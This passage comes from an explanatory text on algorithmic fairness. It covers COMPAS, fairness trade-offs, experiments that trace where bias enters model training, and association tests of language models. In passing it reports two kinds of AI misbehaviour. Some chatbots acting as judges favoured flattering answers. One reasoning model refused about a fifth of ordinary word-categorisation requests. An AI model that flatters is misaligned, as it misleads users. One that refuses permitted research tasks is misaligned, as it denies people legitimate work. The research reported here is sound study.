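The first equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every reliable borrower gets a score of 0 percent and every defaulter a score of 100 percent, so the model never makes a mistake. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical, so many other values of x and y would satisfy them.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Human behaviour can rarely be predicted perfectly, and even when base rates are equal, the only score guaranteed to meet all three conditions is one that gives everybody the base rate, which a lender can't use to distinguish between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so human loan officers would face the same conflict.

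### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs appeared during an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at a US news organisation obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for Black and white defendants, counting any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk:

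| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions and that Northpointe would not disclose the exact calculation. Race is not one of the inputs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

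Northpointe replied that precision was about the same for both races, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records. Chouldechova put the base rates into her identity and held precision for both groups at the white defendants' 59 percent. She found that the tool could then give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants only by missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. She also found that letting precision differ by even 5 percentage points eases the conflict considerably, because it makes a wide range of error rates possible.

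Chouldechova found a large gap at a cutoff of 7 as well as at 4, which some critics called too low. Criminal records did not fully explain the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. If judges automatically added a year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk score, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest.

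The data also had an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had applied a two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. This raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, which made precision look higher than it was. The false positive rate hardly changed because it depends only on people without a new arrest, so the journalists' main finding stands.

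Judges deciding how much weight to give a high score have reason to look at precision, while defendants who will not reoffend have more reason to care about the false positive rate. The dispute over COMPAS was largely about which measure should determine whether the tool was fair.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute many researchers' argument that correcting a model like COMPAS would make it less accurate and so let more dangerous people go free. Since the COMPAS formula is secret, they trained a common statistical model, logistic regression, on 60,789 records of COMPAS scores. Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the records and about 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions, so training had widened the gap.

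They also estimated the effect of race itself by comparing Black people with otherwise similar people, and found that Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher. They say these comparisons control for criminal history, but their list of the dataset's variables has no count of previous arrests, so part of the difference may come from people's criminal records.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then adjusted a model until it flagged Black defendants and others at nearly equal rates, and checked its predictions against records of new arrests. Of the 1,244 people in the data, 441 had a new arrest. The adjusted model reached nearly equal rates by flagging very few people, 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others, where the original had flagged 218 and 82. It wrongly flagged only 3 people, down from 90, but it missed 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest, up from 231. Its predictions were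 correct for 66 percent of people, compared with 74 percent for the original model and 65 percent for a model that flags nobody.

Another adjustment, which aimed at equal error rates, worked better. Accuracy fell only from 77 to 76 percent, and the number of people wrongly flagged fell from 141 to 39. However, the number missed rose from 151 to 261, and the adjusted model flagged only half as many people. Much of the change may therefore have come from flagging fewer people, which a court could do with any model by raising the cutoff. The false positive rates also remained unequal, at about 8 percent for Black defendants and 3 percent for others.

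Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that these losses are misleading because they are losses in accuracy at predicting arrests, while courts want to know about crime, especially violent crime. They cite survey data in which Black people were 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of people arrested for drug offences. If arrests overstate the risk from Black defendants, a model that predicts arrests less well might predict crime just as well or better.

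This is a good reason to doubt the measured loss of accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the real loss is small. The study has no data on who actually committed crimes, and it acknowledges that a fairness adjustment could correct too much or too little. Biased arrests of Black people also can't explain why the first adjusted model missed 171 of the 179 people with a new arrest in the comparison group. The study makes a stronger case against treating arrests as crimes than for its claim that the loss is overstated.

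### Hedden's coins

In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden responded to the conflict by arguing that most of the measures are not requirements of fairness. In his thought experiment, each person holds a coin marked with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent. It does not use room assignments, and no predictor could do better. It seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.

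A predictor that knows each coin's true chance of heads can still fail most of the fairness measures. Suppose room A has 50 coins with a 90 percent chance of heads and 50 with a 10 percent chance, while room B has 50 coins with a 60 percent chance and 50 with a 40 percent chance. The base rates are equal, because on average 50 coins land heads in each room. If the predictor predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50 percent, then among the 50 coins that land tails, it is wrong about 5 in room A and 20 in room B. The false positive rates are therefore 10 and 40 percent, and so are the false negative rates. Precision is 90 percent in room A and 60 percent in room B. With a different mix of coins, the selection rates could differ too.

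Hedden concludes that a measure cannot be necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair predictor can violate it. He keeps only calibration within groups as a requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. If he is right, the proofs don't show that fairness is impossible, because fairness requires only one of the conflicting measures.

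Lily Hu objects to calibration, the measure that he keeps. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some may not be for others. For example, a score of 30 percent could be right for women as a whole even though the true rate is 20 percent for younger women and 40 percent for older ones. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Benjamin Eva, who also judges fairness by whether scores match the facts, accepts that calibration will fail for some groups but thinks that people are likely to care only about socially important ones, such as those defined by race and sex. His answer makes fairness depend on facts about society, and the example of the rooms leaves those facts out.

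Other critics argue that real groups differ from Hedden's rooms in important ways. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for everyone else. Hedden's example doesn't refute this view, because nobody could improve the predictions for room B. A lender with poor data on a minority could often improve its predictions by collecting more data.

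Deborah Hellman treats unequal errors as evidence of unfairness rather than as unfairness itself. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision-maker weighs wrongly detaining someone against wrongly releasing them. In the borrower example, the ratio is one to one in both groups. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it missed, but only about three white defendants for every four. This could mean that the tool's users care less about mistakes that harm Black defendants. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so Hellman thinks the difference needs an explanation and doesn't prove unfairness.

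Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. They are still worth investigating, because an unexplained gap can result from missing data, a badly chosen cutoff or a faulty label.

### Choosing a measure and checking the label

As with the university's predictions of student success, the effect of a score and the measure that matters both depend on how the score is used. False positives harm a group if a high score means jail, but false negatives harm it if a high score means a place on a job training programme. Thomsen argues in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination* that it is often unclear whether a score disadvantages a group before somebody uses it. On this view, nobody can tell from the table of borrowers alone whether the model wrongs group A.

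Choosing a measure therefore requires a judgement about who should bear which mistakes. A developer who picks a measure because it is standard still makes that judgement, but without examining it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) found cases where constraints meant to increase fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

Like estimator bias, all of these measures also take the label as given. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If the police catch offenders from some groups more often than others, comparisons of error rates may be misleading. Some scholars would count only arrests for violent crime, which policing practices probably distort less, but these arrests are rarer, so a model has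 less data to learn from.

A faulty label can create the conflict between measures. Suppose 40 percent of each of two groups commit a crime, but the police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 percent, so the proofs apply even though the groups offend at the same rate. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would avoid the conflict, because it would be calibrated and have perfect precision, with no false positives or false negatives in either group. It would still flag 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, although the same share of each committed a crime.

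## Training experiments that trace where a bias comes from

A gap between two groups' error rates can come from who is in the data, how the police recorded crimes, or the training procedure, and the error rates alone aren't enough to tell which. To find the source, researchers change one stage of training, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models. Bias can enter through how the data are sampled, how outcomes are labelled, the training objective, the model's capacity (how much it can store) and, in language models, post-training.

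Such comparisons need a check on chance, because training is partly random. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as a model's starting parameters. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten copies of a small language model that differed only in their seed. They used pairs of sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and the same sentence with "diligent" instead, and counted how often each model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. On one collection of pairs, the models' overall scores lay within 3.9 percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance were spread over 19.4 points. If the physical appearance score differs by ten points between models trained on different data, the difference may therefore be due to chance alone.

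### What the training text contains

Yahia and colleagues also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. In one model with a billion parameters, stereotyping rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language, and changed little afterwards. The researchers suggest that models learn stereotypes the way they learn any other common pattern of words. As evidence, they found that the more often a stereotyped pair of words occurred together in the training text, the more the model tended to favour it. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000.

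A correlation like this doesn't prove that the word pairs caused the stereotypes, so other researchers edited the text and trained models on the new version. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with models small enough to retrain with little compute. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the collection about 59 percent larger. Bias grew steadily in models trained on the original text, but not in those trained on the balanced text. To test whether the extra text alone had this effect, the researchers also trained models on a collection with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Those models lost as much performance as the ones trained on balanced text but became only slightly less biased, so most of the reduction in bias came from balancing the genders.

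Narrower edits to the training data explain less of a model's bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to a saved checkpoint, found the documents in the next stretch of training data that mentioned certain professions, swapped the gender of the pronouns in them, and repeated that stretch of training. They concluded that existing ways of finding the relevant documents don't fully account for a model's biases. For example, a stereotype about nurses may also come from text that never mentions nurses, or from what the model learned before the edited stretch.

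Changing whole sources of text has mixed results too. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models whose developers had varied only the mixture of training data. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to even on both of their collections of sentence pairs, but raised race scores on one and lowered them on the other. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top tenth raised the overall stereotype score by 3.7 points for one source of text and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Both shifts are smaller than the 3.9 points that changing only the seed produced in the smaller model, so they are weak evidence about the filter.

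The clearest effect comes from an experiment with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. They then fine-tuned models from three families on Twitter posts by US Republicans or Democrats. One model trained on Republican posts produced the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high after "They are" as after "We are", and afterwards they were 6.5 times as high. The odds of a positive sentence were higher after "We are", by a factor of 1.9 before fine-tuning and 4.6 afterwards.

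To test whether the change came from the posts' hostility or their political subject matter, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one small model seven times on different selections of posts. Removing half of the negative "They are" sentences, half of the positive "We are" sentences, or half of both made little difference. Removing all of both brought the two biases back to about the original model's level or below it. Partly cleaning a dataset may therefore do little to reduce these biases. Hu and colleagues used fine-tuning in place of pretraining, which was too expensive to repeat. This may exaggerate the effect, because posts that a model is trained on last, with nothing else mixed in, probably influence it more than the same posts scattered through a huge pretraining dataset.

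### How people label the examples

A representative sample can still have misleading labels, such as when medical spending is used to measure medical need. Real records often combine several such faults, so Baumann generated artificial data to study each kind of bias separately. For chatbots, many of the labels are people's choices between two answers. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. They then use its scores as rewards in post-training, so the chatbot learns to produce whatever the preference model overvalues.

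In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested how preference models respond to five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the preference models' choices between the two versions with the majority choice of three people. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39 percent of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The share of pairs in which these models chose the altered answer differed from the human share by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

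Flattery was an exception, which these reward models favored no more than people did. But three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for people.

The reward models' training data favoured some of these features. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it just 54.4 percent of the time, yet the trained models favoured jargon far more than people did. To counter the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the models further on the new pairs. The average gap between the models' choices and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 points, and disagreement with the majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The models' scores on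 a general test barely changed.

The correction overshot for two features, raising disagreement from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, which the models had not overvalued to begin with. The experiment shows that new labels can weaken a preference, but not that the old labels created it.

### What the objective rewards

A model can be more skewed than its training labels, which researchers call bias amplification. In a 2017 study by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, men were the cooks in 33 percent of the cooking pictures in the training set, but the trained model identified the cook as a man in only 16 percent of the test pictures.

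The objective can produce this result without any further fault in the data, because training rewards correct answers. If a picture doesn't show clearly whether the cook is a man or a woman, a model that always guesses "woman" will be right 67 percent of the time. A model that guesses "woman" in 67 percent of unclear pictures, to match the data, will be right only about 56 percent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Suppose that half of the pictures are unclear and that the model that always guesses "woman" gets all the clear ones right. It will then identify a man in about 16 percent of the pictures, though men are the cooks in 33 percent. The same effect may explain why the model that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained on COMPAS scores widened the gap between Black people and others.

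Zhao and colleagues then left the data and the trained model unchanged, but required the predictions as a whole to stay close to the proportions in the training set. This reduced amplification by more than 40 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. In 2022 Melissa Hall and colleagues found in controlled experiments that amplification varied with a model's capacity, its overconfidence and the amount of training data. Two models trained on equally skewed data can therefore end up with different biases.

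Other changes to the training procedure can affect groups unequally. Differential privacy protects people in the data by limiting how much any one example can change the model and adding random noise. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models on the same data with and without it, and found that it reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. A model has little data to learn from about a rare group, so limiting the effect of each example reduces its accuracy more for that group.

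### How much the model can store

Developers often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run. They can delete parameters (pruning), store each parameter with less precision (quantization), or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned image networks and found that accuracy barely changed overall but fell sharply on a small set of unusual images. In later work on photographs of celebrities, they found that compression mostly harmed performance on underrepresented groups, such as men when the task was to recognise blond hair. Compression apparently removes mostly the patterns that help with only a few images.

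In newer tests on language models, compression sometimes increased bias and sometimes reduced it. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxic language, and that it generally didn't widen the gaps between groups. It also cites earlier studies in which distillation and some kinds of pruning reduced bias, while one quantization method increased it. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 tests, reports that quantization can amplify or suppress social bias in unexpected ways.

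A compressed model may score as less biased because it has become worse at language in general. This could happen if models learn stereotypes along with basic language, as the checkpoint results suggest. In one of the earlier studies, distillation reduced bias but also lowered performance.

### Whether pretraining or post-training fixes a bias

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by training each of two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instruction data, which consist of requests with example answers. They trained each combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74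 percent. They scored the difference between the two answers from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the bias that people usually show.

Models with the same base model had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data, so pretraining affected these biases more than instruction data did. The grouping by base model was still loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, it scored 0.104, while grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

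The base models showed little sign of some of these biases before fine-tuning. On a test of whether a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its usual instruction training, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction depended on the base model. But OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so their training text may not account for the whole difference. Results for Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model.

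Reward models also inherit tendencies from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google, on the same preference data with the same settings. Each model then scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took about 100,000 human preferences, which still did not close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

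*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias: reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on. A preference for "love" over "freedom" harms nobody, but these results mean that a company can't assume its reward model reflects only the preferences of the people who supplied the data.

### Post-training and older applicants

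Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a larger role for post-training. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different developer, on hiring decisions. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles, and the model chose which applicant to interview. They drew job titles, skills and degrees for 76 occupations from labour-market data. They gave one of the two applicants a name that suggested a race and a sex, and a graduation date that suggested an age under 35 or over 45, which made eight versions of each profile that were otherwise identical. Every model judged each profile version 20 times, with that applicant listed first in half of the trials. This produced 121,600 decisions per model version.

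In the base models, the callback rate for older applicants was 2.1 percentage points lower than for younger ones. After post-training, it was 5.7 points lower. The gap widened in eight of the ten models and narrowed in the other two. Changes by race and sex were smaller and less consistent. Black applicants gained about 1.5 points overall, but almost all of this came from two models whose base versions had strongly disfavoured them.

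Bone and colleagues also measured systemic exclusion, the rejection of the same person across a market. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that applicant back less than half the time. If each model rejected half of the applicants, about 1 percent would be excluded if the models decided independently, and 50 percent if they agreed perfectly. The rate was 5.6 percent for the base models and 17.3 percent for the post-trained ones. Most of the rise came from greater agreement about qualifications, since post-trained models were better at matching applicants' skills and experience to the job. But the exclusion rate averaged 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

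The size of these figures depends on the task. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two people, exclusion rose from under 1 percent in the base models to 47–55 percent in the post-trained models, depending on the group. Age bias again increased after post-training, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The developer of Olmo publishes checkpoints from within post-training, so the researchers could look for the stage responsible. The age gap was 5.1 points in the base model and 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. It was 9.4 points after training on preferences and 9.3 after the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. The model's ability to match applicants to jobs also improved most during supervised fine-tuning. These results come from a single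 model. The researchers did not vary the example answers, so they can't say what in that stage widened the gap.

Post-training may have taught the models to use the profiles at all. The base version of Granite, IBM's model, did not respond measurably to applicants' qualifications or age. After post-training, it responded strongly to qualifications and had an age gap of 10 points. The base model may already have had an age bias that became visible only when the model began to use the graduation date. This can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of another model, GLM 4, already responded strongly to skills, and its age gap still grew from about 6 to 13 points after post-training.

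Bone and colleagues measured decisions, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences, partly because early checkpoints often couldn't give valid answers to questions. This difference could explain why their findings seem to conflict. Yahia and colleagues' stereotype scores stayed nearly flat through post-training, which could leave a model's associations mostly intact and still change how much they affect its choices.

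### Is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020 people shared a picture of a white man that a sharpening tool had produced from a blurred photograph of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that the tool had learned from pictures of mainly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Hooker argued against LeCun's general claim in a 2021 essay, using her compression experiments to show that a model's design can increase or reduce the harm caused by skewed data.

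Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that algorithms can be biased, though many people think this is impossible because algorithms are only mathematics. An algorithm, in Stinson's account, is a set of rules for a particular task, and rules that are harmless in one task can discriminate in another. In 2020, for example, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but hired teachers too slowly to start every class on time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks. The data were accurate, so the bias did not come from errors in them.

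The training experiments are better evidence against LeCun than the boards' use of the list, because they keep the data fixed. Pruning, differential privacy and a constraint on predictions all changed how a model treated different groups without changing the training examples. In the case of the list, LeCun could answer that the fault lay in how the boards used it, and that nobody trained a model. His own example also suggests more than one cause. He said that the training pictures were *mainly* of white people and that the tool made *everyone* look white. The data can explain why the output skewed white, but going from most to all is amplification, which depends on the training objective.

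Bias has sources other than data, although data often determine its direction. Training on balanced text prevented gender bias from growing in small models, and training on partisan posts made models more hostile. If "data" includes human preferences and the example answers used in post-training, data may also account for much of the bias that post-training adds. But a bias that starts in the data doesn't have to be fixed there. Zhao and colleagues reduced bias amplification without changing the training set, whereas removing Reddit from the training text improved some scores and worsened others.

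Finding the stage where a bias enters doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Stinson separates the two questions, because people who collect a skewed dataset may have been careless or may have had no way to know it was skewed.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the leading commercial models because they lack the necessary access. To repeat a stretch of training, Nadkarni and colleagues needed the saved parameters, the exact data in their original order, and the internal state of the training procedure. Bone and colleagues needed base versions of the models, so they could study only open ones, and they chose models small enough to run on a single processor. Bharadwaj and colleagues could measure how often commercial chatbots favoured flattery, but they could examine training labels only for the open reward models.

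Outsiders therefore usually can't trace a closed model's tendency to a particular stage of training. Results from open models suggest where to look, but a company with different data and post-training may get a different result. Model size may also matter. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma in their preference for "freedom" or "love" generally grew with model size, so tests on small models may underestimate some tendencies of large ones.

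The companies could run these experiments themselves, but they are expensive. According to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), developers often can't afford to retrain a model for every data mixture they are considering, so they rely on rules of thumb and small-scale trials.

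## Tests of learned associations and stereotypes

Outsiders who can't retrain a closed model can still test what it has learned. An association test measures how strongly a model links a group with an attribute, such as women with family. Researchers first ran these tests on word vectors, which many language programs relied on before chatbots. They later adapted the tests to models that outsiders can only query.

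### How words become vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often about 300 of them, that represents a word. A training program adjusts the numbers until the similarity between two words' vectors reflects how often the words appear near each other in a large collection of text. Words with similar uses, such as "nurse" and "doctor", end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

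Psychologists have measured associations in people since 1998 with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants sort names and words as fast as they can with two keys. They tend to be quicker when male names share a key with career words and female names share one with family words than when the pairing is switched. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this idea to word vectors, also known as word embeddings. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines in place of reaction times. For a name w, a set of career words A and a set of family words B, the association is

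s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

Suppose four names have these values:

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Paul | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Lisa | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The effect size is the average s of the male names minus the average s of the female names, divided by the standard deviation of all four values. In this example it is (0.04 + 0.04)/0.05 = 1.6, and the maximum is 2.

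To check whether chance could explain the gap, the test divides the same names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four names can be divided in only six ways, so even the most extreme result would come up one time in six. Caliskan and colleagues used eight male and eight female names, which can be divided in 12,870 ways.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on word vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male names were more closely associated with career and female names with family, with an effect size of 1.81. Male terms were more closely associated with science and female terms with the arts, with an effect size of 1.24. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, and European American names were closer to them than African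 American names were. Vectors trained on news articles also gave large effects. In people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for career and family had an effect size of 0.72. This can't be compared directly with the WEAT result to judge whether the vectors were more biased than people, because the WEAT measures variation among words and the IAT measures variation among people.

Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name was associated with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women.

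*Science* published the study in 2017. The word vectors it used are now dated, partly because each word had only one vector, whatever its meaning in a sentence. But the study showed that a program can pick up stereotypes from ordinary text even if nobody labels the text or asks it to make decisions about people.

### Removing the gender direction

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors. They used the differences between the vectors for pairs of words such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed the component in that direction from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

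*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information survived the correction. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards men before the correction and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched gender 99.9 percent of the time with the original vectors and 92.5 percent of the time with the corrected ones. "Nurse" had lost its link to "she" but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the correction barely changed how similar ordinary words were to one another.

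Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the corrected words, and it predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy. A second correction method trained new vectors with gender confined to one removable number. It left less detectable bias in the clustering test (86 percent accuracy) but more in the classifier test (97 percent).

A low score on an association test may therefore mean only that the developers removed what the test measures. A résumé classifier built on corrected vectors could still favour men by favouring words typical of men's careers, which act as proxies for gender.

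### Chatbots that pass direct tests

Companies often keep a chatbot's internal vectors private, so *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests that need only the chatbot's answers. The researchers first confirmed that GPT-4 looked unbiased when asked directly. For example, when a question about two people didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time.

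Bai and colleagues gave models two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, such as wedding and office terms, and told them to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia, plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and a balanced one scores 0. In one run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to girls and five of seven sciences to boys, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to be more biased.

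These scores may exaggerate how strong the associations are. A model that only slightly favours "white" for each pleasant word will still score 1 if it always gives its most likely answer. The same happened with the image model that guessed "woman" for every unclear picture of a cook.

To see whether the associations affected choices, Bai and colleagues had models write profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In decisions like this, the models disadvantaged marginalised groups more often than chance, though the decisions were less biased than the word lists. For GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high with a fully stereotyped word list as with a balanced one.

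That figure comes from prompts in which GPT-4 did both tasks one after the other, so the words it had just assigned may have influenced its decision. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions may also be less realistic because they closely mirrored the word lists. GPT-4's answers were less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it divided two roles between two people. A manager who asks a chatbot to split two jobs between a man and a woman therefore has more reason to worry about bias than one who asks whether a single applicant is qualified.

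Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found that stronger associations also predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. The average association score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status, and having the models reason step by step did not significantly reduce the scores. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word test with reasoning switched off and on, and found that reasoning reduced bias only in some cases. Developers therefore can't rely on reasoning to remove these associations.

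### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), is roughly comparable to reaction time in the IAT. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) told five such models either to put men with career and women with family, or the reverse. They then asked each model to categorize a name, such as Steve, and counted the tokens it used before choosing a category. They ran ten tests of this kind, each with 20 different wordings.

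Four of the models generally used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more on average. The differences were smaller for DeepSeek-R1.

The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reversed the pattern on race and gender. For example, it used about 67 more tokens when it had to pair men with career and women with family. It also refused 21 percent of all requests, and 84 percent of those refusals came when the instruction matched the stereotype. o3-mini refused less often, but 85 percent of its refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype.

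Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training probably caused the reversal. Claude's reasoning discussed bias far more than that of the other models whose reasoning they could read. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude mentioned the IAT by name mostly when the instruction went against the stereotype, and it wrote less in those cases.

Extra tokens don't necessarily indicate prejudice. All five models, including Claude, used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, and a preference for flowers harms no one. Lee's post about the study, also titled *Implicit Bias-like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, compares the effect to traffic lights. If red suddenly meant go, drivers would hesitate because they had learned the opposite rule.

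In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism that would explain both cases. They found that a reasoning model forms a first guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reason for too long when its later steps conflict with that guess. Men's names appear more often near career words in the training text, so an instruction to put Steve with family could create such a conflict.

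Token counts are therefore good evidence that a model has learned to expect one pairing over another, but weak evidence that it would treat people unfairly. To separate prejudice from unfamiliarity, researchers would need neutral pairings that are as rare in text as the ones that break stereotypes. They would also need to show that the extra reasoning changes a decision, since a model that uses more tokens to pair Steve with family may still do so correctly every time.

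### How a question benchmark works

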